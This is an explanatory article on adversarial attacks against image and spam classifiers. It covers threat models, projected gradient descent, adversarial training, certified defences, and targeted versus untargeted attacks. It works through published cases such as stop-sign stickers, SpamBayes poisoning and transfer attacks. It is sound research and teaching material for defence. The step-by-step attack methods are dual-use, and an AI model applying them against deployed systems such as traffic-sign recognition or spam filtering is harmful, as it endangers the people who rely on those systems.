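# How defences against adversarial inputs are classified: out-of-distribution inputs, known and unknown attacks, targeted and untargeted attacks

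## Adversarial inputs and threat models

An adversarial input is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model fail. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Attacks on spam filters came earlier. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. About a decade later, researchers found the same weakness in deep neural networks. A defence is a way of building or running a model so that such inputs no longer make it fail. No defence covers all adversarial inputs, and researchers specify which ones a defence covers using definitions that come mostly from work on images.

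### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. It receives a grey-scale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as probabilities, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

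The loss measures how badly the model does on an input whose correct label is known. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the average loss. An attacker can use the same calculus to increase the loss by changing the input while holding the parameters fixed.

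Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, δ for the change and f(x)<sub>c</sub> for the score of class c. The attack succeeds when

$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon .$$

The first condition requires a wrong answer, and the second limits the change to a budget ε, the largest change that the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. All the versions x + δ within the budget form the perturbation set. An input that meets both conditions is an adversarial example. This term is narrower than adversarial input because it requires closeness to an ordinary original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, exclude hidden voice commands because the audio, though it triggers a phone's speech recogniser, does not resemble any original recording.

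The literature mostly uses three distances. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. The l2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker limited to an l-infinity distance of ε may change every pixel value by up to ε.

The choice of norm affects which perturbations a defence covers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers in such an image by 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255, the change is within the l-infinity budget, but its l2 size is about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. If the attacker instead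 changes a single number by 0.5, the change is within the l2 budget but is about sixteen times the l-infinity budget. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so a defence built for one is not guaranteed to work against the other.

The set of allowed inputs is also limited by the range of pixel values, which runs from 0 to 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that standard l1 attacks did not properly account for this limit. Its corrected attack was stronger and revealed that earlier papers had overestimated the l1 robustness of their models.

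Researchers pick budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. No classifier could withstand such an attack, so budgets also have a hard upper limit.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can work as attacks. A linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The l-infinity size of the change stays at ε, but its effect grows with n, and images have a great many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues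 argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence itself. Drawing on the philosophy of science, the paper argues that without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works, or any experiment could.

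An attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer. Most papers now call the second kind a targeted attack, although an older usage gives that name to an attack on specific inputs or users. In some tasks, attackers benefit mainly from one kind of error. The author of a malicious program gains if a malware detector passes it as harmless, but nobody gains much if the detector flags a harmless program as malicious.

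*Knowledge.* In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send queries and see the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just a label. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its parameters. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its workings are public. They allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out from queries. White-box testing has become the most common kind, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), because it permits the strongest attacks and so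 measures a defence most accurately.

For images, the attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation set. In other domains, the altered input may not need to stay close to the original. A malware author can rewrite a program heavily, as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that l-infinity and l2 limits are a poor match for real attackers, but defend them as a useful minimum because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Withstanding small changes doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand anything else.

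The threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking a defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand l2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues consider an l-infinity attack of size 0.1 worth publishing but do not count it as breaking the defence. Similarly, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states that success rates obtained under different threat models or for different goals are not comparable.

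An attacker's capability also includes when they can interfere. In an evasion attack, the subject here, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes earlier, for instance by adding manipulated examples to the training data. Some attacks, such as backdoor attacks, require interference at both stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, describes a backdoor attack as one in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the model an input containing the same pattern.

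### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). It extends the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues by taking many small steps instead of a single larger one. In the l-infinity version that Mądry and colleagues used, the attacker does the following.

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
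2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project: wherever a value has strayed outside the budget, bring it back to the nearest allowed value. The same goes for values outside the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If the model still answers correctly, try again from another random start.

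In symbols, with Π for the projection onto the perturbation set, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

For example, a pixel may have a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108, the highest value the budget allows. The word "descent" refers to the negative of the loss, so the attacker is increasing the loss itself.

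PGD can get stuck on a local peak and miss a worse adversarial example elsewhere in the set. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The experiment tested only gradient-based search and did not rule out isolated peaks that such a search fails to find.

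### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the defender runs PGD against the current version of the network and then updates the parameters on the altered images, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

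In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ in the allowed set Δ that does the most harm. The defender chooses parameters that minimise the average harm from these worst-case changes, which is the outer minimum. If the defender could reduce that average to nearly zero, no allowed change would fool the network. In practice PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so this guarantee applies only to an ideal solution.

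The quality of the inner attack used in training greatly affects robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step adversarial examples of handwritten digits, which reduced its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues later trained networks against the one-step attack at larger budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples the attack produces and had no robustness against PGD.

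Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained against 7-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Accuracy against 7-step PGD was higher, at 64.2%, when the attacker knew less about the network and had to build the examples on a separately trained copy, then transfer them.

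This robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The same architecture reached 95.2% on such images when Mądry and colleagues trained it in the normal way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports a modest loss of clean accuracy for its own method and calls this a common trade-off. The trade-off is now a research topic in its own right, and *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 to measure it against ordinary classifiers.

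### Certified defence by randomised smoothing

Adversarial training leaves open whether a better attack would succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no input in a stated perturbation set changes the output, and randomised smoothing is the version that first scaled to large images. The defender takes any classifier, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, and returns the class that comes up most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class has probability at least p<sub>A</sub> under the noise, and every other class at most p<sub>B</sub>, then no change with an l2 size below

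$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where Φ<sup>-1</sup> is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. The proof does not depend on how the attacker searches, or on anything inside the classifier. It is a proof about l2 changes only, and since the defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, it holds with very high probability instead of certainty. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, with a model that got 67% right when nobody attacked. At radius 3 they certified 12%, and clean accuracy was down to 44%. More noise buys a larger radius and blurs the picture.

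### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 images when they are clean and 55 when they are attacked, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 55%. The ten images that it misclassified when clean count as errors in both figures. A paper on attacks might instead report a success rate of 39%, because the attack caused errors on 35 of the 90 images that the model had classified correctly.

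The 55% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In the ideal definition that Croce and colleagues use, an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every change in the perturbation set, and no one can check every change. If a second attack also left 55 images correctly classified, but only 48 survived both attacks, the bound would fall to 48%. AutoAttack, the test that RobustBench uses, applies this reasoning by running four attacks in turn, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Certificates give a lower bound. If the defender can prove that 30 of the images are safe, the true robust accuracy lies between 30% and 48%.

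### Three questions about one road sign

A robust accuracy of 55% therefore means little without a description of the attack and the threat model. Three distinctions make up much of that description: whether the input comes from the distribution the model was trained on, whether the defender anticipated the attack, and whether the attacker needs one particular output or any wrong one.

The answers can vary independently, even for a single object. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign, in a pattern meant to look like graffiti, to make a classifier output "Speed Limit 45". The classifier did so in every image from the laboratory test and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from video shot in a moving car.

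Whether a photograph of a stop sign with stickers on it is out-of-distribution depends on the training data. It is out-of-distribution if the training set contains only clean signs, but not if the set contains many similarly vandalised ones. Any shift is in the appearance of the input (a covariate shift) rather than in the set of classes (a semantic shift), because the object is still a stop sign. Knowing whether the photograph is out-of-distribution does not establish whether the defender anticipated the attack. Vandalised signs may have entered the training data by accident, and a defender who expects stickers may still train only on clean signs and handle stickers in another way, for example by covering parts of each image in turn and checking that the prediction stays the same.

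The attacker's goal can change while both of those facts stay the same. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped their images less carefully, the classifier output "Speed Limit 45" in 70% of cases on average and a wrong class of any kind in 90%. In the 20% of cases where it output a different wrong class, the stickers would have worked for an attacker who only wanted the car not to stop, but not for one who needed that speed limit.

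## Two meanings of a targeted attack

In the older sense, from computer security, a "targeted attack" must hit particular inputs or users. In the current sense, it must produce a particular wrong output. Biggio and Roli call the choice of inputs or users attack specificity, and the choice of wrong output error specificity.

### Choosing the inputs

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sets out the older meaning using the example of an intrusion detection system, which classifies network traffic as normal or malicious. The paper describes an attack's specificity as a continuous spectrum. At the targeted end, the attacker cares about one input or a small set, such as a particular intrusion that has to get through. At the indiscriminate end, the attacker wants to get an intrusion through but doesn't care which one.

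In practice, "indiscriminate" covers two different attackers. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who tries many messages and is content if any one of them passes the filter, and an attacker who wants the filter to block a large part of all legitimate email. The spammer needs only one success, which is easier than getting a given message through, while the second attacker needs many. Similarly, if an image classifier has a robust accuracy of 55%, an attacker who may pick any test image will easily find one that works, but an attacker who needs one particular image will fail more often than not.

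Two attacks on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, show the difference between specific and indiscriminate attacks. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues designed them in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), and Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) later used them to illustrate the specificity axis. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate email, then combines the scores of the words in a new message. Both attacks poison the training data, so neither is an evasion attack. The attacker sends emails that are later used to train the filter as examples of spam, which raises the spam scores of the words in them.

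In the dictionary attack, the emails contain an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words, which makes legitimate messages of every kind look like spam to the filter. After adding 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000, Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends only words likely to be in it. They tested this on 20 randomly chosen emails, with an inbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. When the attacker guessed just 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. Both attacks cause the filter to treat legitimate email as spam, and differ only in which messages they must affect.

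Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to two classes, harmful and benign, and said that extending it to more classes was not straightforward. They used a separate axis for the kind of error, which was either letting harmful inputs in or keeping benign ones out. With only two classes, an attacker could choose nothing about the output beyond the kind of error.

### Choosing the output

An image classifier with a thousand classes can be wrong in 999 ways. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, listed four goals for an attacker on such a model:

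- Confidence reduction: the model becomes less sure of its answer.
- Misclassification: the model outputs any class other than the original one.
- Targeted misclassification: the attacker produces an input that the model assigns to a chosen class.
- Source-target misclassification: the attacker takes a specific input and makes the model assign it to a chosen class.

An untargeted attack aims for misclassification. Targeted and source-target misclassification both count as targeted attacks in the current sense, but they differ in the input. For targeted misclassification, the attacker may create the input from scratch. Papernot and colleagues give the example of "fooling images", patterns that look like noise to a person but that a network confidently labels as, say, a television. Source-target misclassification requires an existing image, and it was the goal of their own experiments. They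 altered images of handwritten digits so that the network classified them as any other digit they chose, with a success rate of 97.1%, while changing 4.02% of the pixels on average.

The list therefore isn't strictly ordered by difficulty. An attacker who can submit pure noise doesn't have to stay close to an original image, and may have an easier time than one who must start from a given photograph, even if any wrong answer will do.

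Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, attribute the two meanings of "targeted" to this change of subject. Intrusion detection is mostly a two-class problem, so the attacker had only one wrong output to aim for, and "targeted" could only usefully describe the input. Choosing a particular output became worthwhile once classifiers had thousands of classes.

### Definitions that mix the two

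Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, encountered the conflict between the two meanings when they extended an evasion method from two classes to many and tried it on a humanoid robot's vision system. They named the two output goals error-generic and error-specific. They explain in a footnote that they avoided Papernot and colleagues' terms "targeted" and "indiscriminate" because of the confusion with the earlier meaning. Biggio and Roli, who also co-wrote the robot paper, repeated the footnote in their 2018 review, but a figure in that review labels its two panels "Targeted evasion" and "Indiscriminate evasion", where the caption uses error-specific and error-generic.

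The newer meaning became the more common one anyway, and it has spread to the field where the older one began. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), a paper on evading intrusion detection, defines a targeted attack by the class the attacker chooses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) even uses "indiscriminate" for an attack that accepts any wrong class. The older meaning is still used. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) take it directly from Huang and colleagues. Either meaning is workable if an author uses it consistently.

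Some recent definitions mix the two meanings. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, define a targeted attack as one that degrades the model on specific patterns or inputs, and an untargeted attack as one that aims to cause any misclassification. Under these definitions, an attack that aims for any wrong answer on one chosen photograph is both targeted and untargeted, while an attack that forces every photograph into one chosen class is neither. The slip does not affect their measurements, because they state separately that their attacks aim only at misclassification, but a reader who relied on the definitions could not tell what a result for "targeted attacks" covered. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, also combine the two meanings when they describe targeted attacks as focused on "a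 particular class/sample".

Keeping the questions apart gives four kinds of attack:

| | One chosen wrong output | Any wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific inputs** | A person alters their own face image to pass as a particular authorised user | A wanted person alters their own face image so that a surveillance system takes them for anyone else |
| **Indiscriminate inputs** | An attacker makes a classifier assign every altered image to the same class | An attacker finds one small pattern that causes errors when added to almost any image |

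The two face examples come from Melis and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on deep networks, describes the attack that sends everything to one class. Li and colleagues cite the single pattern, known as a universal perturbation, as an extreme case of an untargeted attack.

Some attackers also require that the model keep working on everything else. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) examines attacks that poison the training data so that the model moves one test image from its true class to a class the attacker chose, while all other predictions stay the same. Success varied substantially among 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, so an average success rate is a poor guide to the risk for any particular image.

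The attacker also need not know each specific input in advance. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), the attack targets every input that carries a trigger pattern, and it succeeds if the model gives all of them the same chosen label. The paper contrasts this with attacks that select inputs by class, such as making a model classify all stop signs as "go" signs. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) has clearer terms for such cases. An attack is "feature-targeted" if it depends on a trigger and "label-targeted" if it aims at a chosen class, and it can be both.

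### The two output goals in symbols

An untargeted attack only has to make the top-scoring class differ from the correct label y. If the attacker has chosen a wrong class k, the condition becomes, within the same budget,

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c = k .$$

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) covers both goals with a target set T, the outputs that the attacker will accept. T contains only k for a targeted attack and every class except y for an untargeted attack.

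The attacker needs only a small change to projected gradient descent to switch goals, which is to descend the loss for the chosen label instead of climbing the loss for the correct one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, k)\right).$$

Biggio and Roli use differences between scores instead of a loss. Their attacker maximises one of the following quantities, and has succeeded once it is positive:

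$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{l\neq y} f(x+\delta)_l - f(x+\delta)_y, \qquad \text{targeted: } f(x+\delta)_k - \max_{l\neq k} f(x+\delta)_l .$$

An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class scores higher than the correct one, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the attacker's chosen class scores higher than every other class.

### A stop sign with four possible answers

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a stop sign these logits: stop 5, yield 4, no entry 2, speed limit 1. Suppose also that, for each unit of budget, an attacker can narrow the gap between stop's logit and that of a wrong class by up to 20 for yield, 40 for no entry and 25 for speed limit. Dividing each gap by its maximum rate gives the smallest budget at which that class's logit equals stop's.

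| Wrong class | Gap to stop | Gap closed per unit of budget | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| No entry | 3 | 40 | 0.075 |
| Speed limit | 4 | 25 | 0.16 |

An untargeted attacker can choose whichever wrong class needs the smallest perturbation, here 0.05. An attacker who wants "speed limit" needs 0.16, more than three times as much. These figures depend on both the size of each logit gap and how fast the attacker can close it. The gap for "no entry" is three times the gap for "yield", but it closes twice as fast, so "no entry" needs only 1.5 times the perturbation.

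In a linear model, the rates follow from the weights. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the scores of class k and class y by (w<sub>k</sub> − w<sub>y</sub>)·δ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the change is at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights, and that sum is the rate. In a neural network, the rates vary from point to point, so the division is only an approximation.

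The figures for no entry and speed limit also assume that no third class overtakes. The change of 0.16 that brings speed limit level with stop may also raise yield above both, in which case the classifier would output "yield" and the attacker would need a larger change. The figure of 0.05 doesn't depend on this assumption, because no other class can draw level with stop after so small a change. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with real classifiers, where the regions of other classes can lie between the original class and the target, and targeted examples usually end up farther from the original image.

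### The minimum over targets

The untargeted attacker's advantage does not depend on the numbers chosen for the stop sign. Let d<sub>k</sub>(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier output class k, and d(x) the size of the smallest change that makes it output anything but y. Every wrong answer is some particular class, so the changes that cause a wrong answer are exactly those that cause yield, together with those that cause no entry, and so on through the list. The smallest change in the whole collection is the smallest of the separate minima:

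$$d(x) = \min_{k \neq y} d_k(x).$$

If d(x) is larger than the budget, then so is every d<sub>k</sub>(x). A model that resists all untargeted attacks on an input therefore resists all targeted ones too, under the same threat model. Resisting attacks towards one target does not guarantee resistance to untargeted attacks. With a budget of 0.1, nobody can turn the stop sign into a speed limit, and a defender who tested only that target would report success, but an attacker who accepts any error needs only half that budget. The defender would have to test every wrong class to draw a conclusion about untargeted attacks. Attackers use the same relation to build untargeted attacks from targeted ones. *Adversarial Examples* lists running several targeted attacks and keeping the smallest successful change as one way to do this.

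The rule is about the smallest change that exists, which an actual attack may not find. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) tests a two-class model protected by defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened probabilities of another. Simple targeted attacks got past the defence, but the untargeted versions behaved differently. The paper suggests that the attacks got through because they were targeted. With two classes, however, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, so the difference must come from how they search. One likely cause is that when a model is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of the loss for that answer is close to zero and gives an untargeted attack little to follow, while the gradient of the loss for the other class remains large.

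### Hard cases

With only two classes, the minimum runs over a single target, so error specificity no longer distinguishes attacks. Attack specificity still does, as the dictionary and focused attacks show. SpamBayes is a borderline case because it has a third label, "unsure". Nelson and colleagues consider legitimate email marked unsure almost as harmful as legitimate email marked spam, and plot the two results separately. An attack is untargeted if the attacker is satisfied with either label, and targeted if the attacker accepts only "spam".

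In face recognition, *Adversarial Examples* treats evading recognition, which it calls "dodging", as untargeted and impersonation as targeted. This distinction works for a system that picks a name from a long list, but not for a phone that checks only whether a face belongs to its owner. The phone has two possible answers, and a stranger who wants to unlock it needs the only wrong one, so impersonation there is no more specific than any other error. The particular wrong output can also matter in dodging. A wanted person gains little from being mistaken for someone else on the same watchlist, so the target set that matches their interest excludes those people.

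ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, so an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the prediction from husky to malamute, an error that few users would mind. A defender who cares only about larger mistakes can choose a target set between a single class and all incorrect classes, such as all classes that are not dogs. The smallest change to the input that succeeds is the minimum over the classes in that set, so enlarging the set can make the attack easier but never harder.

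Li and colleagues mention another stricter goal, pushing the correct class out of the model's top k answers. No target set can express this goal, because it depends on the ranking below first place. For the stop sign with k = 2, two wrong classes would have to rank above stop, which takes a budget of at least 0.075.

The stop sign example has a similar problem to the dog-breed one. The smallest perturbation that causes an error changes the label to "yield", which would still make a car slow down. An attacker who wants the car to cross the junction at full speed needs the label "speed limit", which requires a budget of 0.16.

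## How the attacker's goal changes measured robustness

In the stop sign example, an attacker who needed "speed limit" required about three times the budget of an attacker who would accept any error. Those logits were invented, but Carlini and Wagner found gaps of similar size in real networks. For each image, they recorded how large a change their attack needed in three cases:

- Best case: the attacker tries every wrong class and keeps the one that needs the smallest change.
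- Average case: the attacker draws one wrong class at random.
- Worst case: the attacker has to reach the class that needs the largest change.

The best case amounts to an untargeted attack. "Best" and "worst" mean best and worst for the attacker, so the worst case is the easiest test for a defence. The table gives the average size of the changes for three sets of images, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes.

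| | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 distance | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 distance | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, l2 distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity distance | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, number of pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

In l2 distance, reaching the hardest target class took about twice as much change as reaching the easiest on MNIST, three times as much on CIFAR-10 and seven times as much on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image, and trying the rest could only have widened the range. The ratio also depends heavily on the distance measure. On ImageNet it was 2.5 in l-infinity but more than 100 in the number of pixels changed. With an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could make the network misclassify a typical ImageNet photograph, but could not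 make it assign a typical randomly chosen class.

The attack behind these figures reached every target it tried. With a weaker attack, the same undefended ImageNet network can look almost immune to targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. It caused some error on every image, but it reached a random target on only 2% of images and the hardest target on none. Taking many small steps instead raised those two rates to 99% and 98%.

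### Transfer between models

An attacker who cannot inspect a model can build adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested how much transfer depends on the attacker's goal in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and gave each photograph a target label very different in meaning from the true one. They then built adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the others.

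When untargeted adversarial images built on one network were tested on other networks, those networks classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Targeted images always produced the chosen label on the network used to build them, but did so only 0% to 4% of the time on the other networks.

To explain the difference, Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that all five networks assigned to images on a two-dimensional slice of image space around one photograph. The boundary of the correct class lay in nearly the same place for every network, but farther out the networks assigned different labels. A change that moves the image across the boundary for one network therefore often does so for another, but the second network may assign a different wrong class.

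How often targeted images transferred depended on the attack as well as on the networks. When Liu and colleagues built each image against four networks at once, the fifth gave the attacker's chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, although the changes to the images were also somewhat larger. The three highest rates occurred when the fifth network was a version of ResNet, a design also represented among the four. Untargeted images built the same way, with smaller changes, reduced the fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less.

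Liu and colleagues also submitted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service whose model and training data they did not know. Of the targeted images built on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true one, but only 18% received labels close to the target, so the measured success rate would depend on the attacker's goal. The researchers had to judge closeness themselves because the service's labels differed from ImageNet's. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* that targeted attacks can transfer even between models with no classes in common, if the attacker uses related classes in their own model as stand-ins.

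A competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference had separate tracks for untargeted and targeted attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, report that entrants attacked 5,000 unpublished images and could not query the defences. An untargeted attack earned a point when a defence gave any wrong label, and a targeted attack only when the defence gave the assigned label. A team from Tsinghua University won both tracks, scoring 0.78 out of 1 for its untargeted attack and 0.40 for its targeted one. One untargeted entry fooled every defence on at least 34% of images, but every targeted entry failed on all images against at least one defence.

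The winning team saw no transfer of its targeted attacks to other networks, so it aimed them at several widely used ones. Its score of 0.40 was probably due in large part to defenders building on the same networks.

The organisers scored each defence on its average accuracy against targeted and untargeted attacks. If a targeted attack missed its target but caused a different error, neither side got a point. Weak attacks of either kind raised the average. The winning defence scored 95% overall but only 12% against the attack that was most effective against it.

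Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) later measured untargeted transfer on a much larger scale in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, running nine attacks across 181 models. They used only untargeted attacks because these are easier to carry out. Attacks on defended models worked better when the source model, on which the attacker built the images, was also defended. Even the least effective defended source lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points more than undefended sources on CIFAR-10, and by 1.7 points more on ImageNet. Against undefended models, undefended sources did better, by 49 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. These results include every error, so they don't measure how often an attacker can produce a particular label.

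### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known dispute over a test that used only targeted attacks concerns adversarial logit pairing. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced a penalty to adversarial training that grows with the difference between the model's logits for an original image and for its adversarial version. This trains the model to give both images similar scores for every class, as well as the same label.

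On ImageNet, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attacks. Their version of adversarial training without the penalty reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. All the attacks took at most 10 steps and were targeted, either at a random class or at the class the model considered least likely. They also used targeted attacks to generate the training examples.

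In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model with the same budget and random targets, but let the attack run for up to 1,000 steps. The model classified 0.6% of images correctly, gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6%, and gave some other wrong class for the remaining 0.8%. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

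| Test at a budget of 16/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Targeted, at most 10 steps (Kannan and colleagues) | 27.9% |
| Targeted, up to 1,000 steps (Engstrom and colleagues) | 0.6% |
| Untargeted (Engstrom and colleagues) | 0.1% |

Of the total fall of 27.8 points, 27.3 came without any change of goal, and the switch to an untargeted attack added 0.5. The 27.3 points may not be due entirely to the stronger attack, because Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the published results came from different models, which they had not released. The best evidence that the number of steps mattered is that the released model's accuracy fell significantly when Engstrom and colleagues ran the original evaluation code with 100 steps instead of the default 20. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found that the defence sometimes made it bumpier, so gradient descent took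 longer to reach an adversarial example and a short attack could stop before finding one.

The small difference between the two goals in the re-test doesn't show that the goal is unimportant, because the longer targeted attack had already reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and an untargeted attack could lower it by at most another 0.6 points. A 10-step untargeted attack would have shown how much the choice of goal contributed to the 27.9% figure, but the original evaluation didn't include one.

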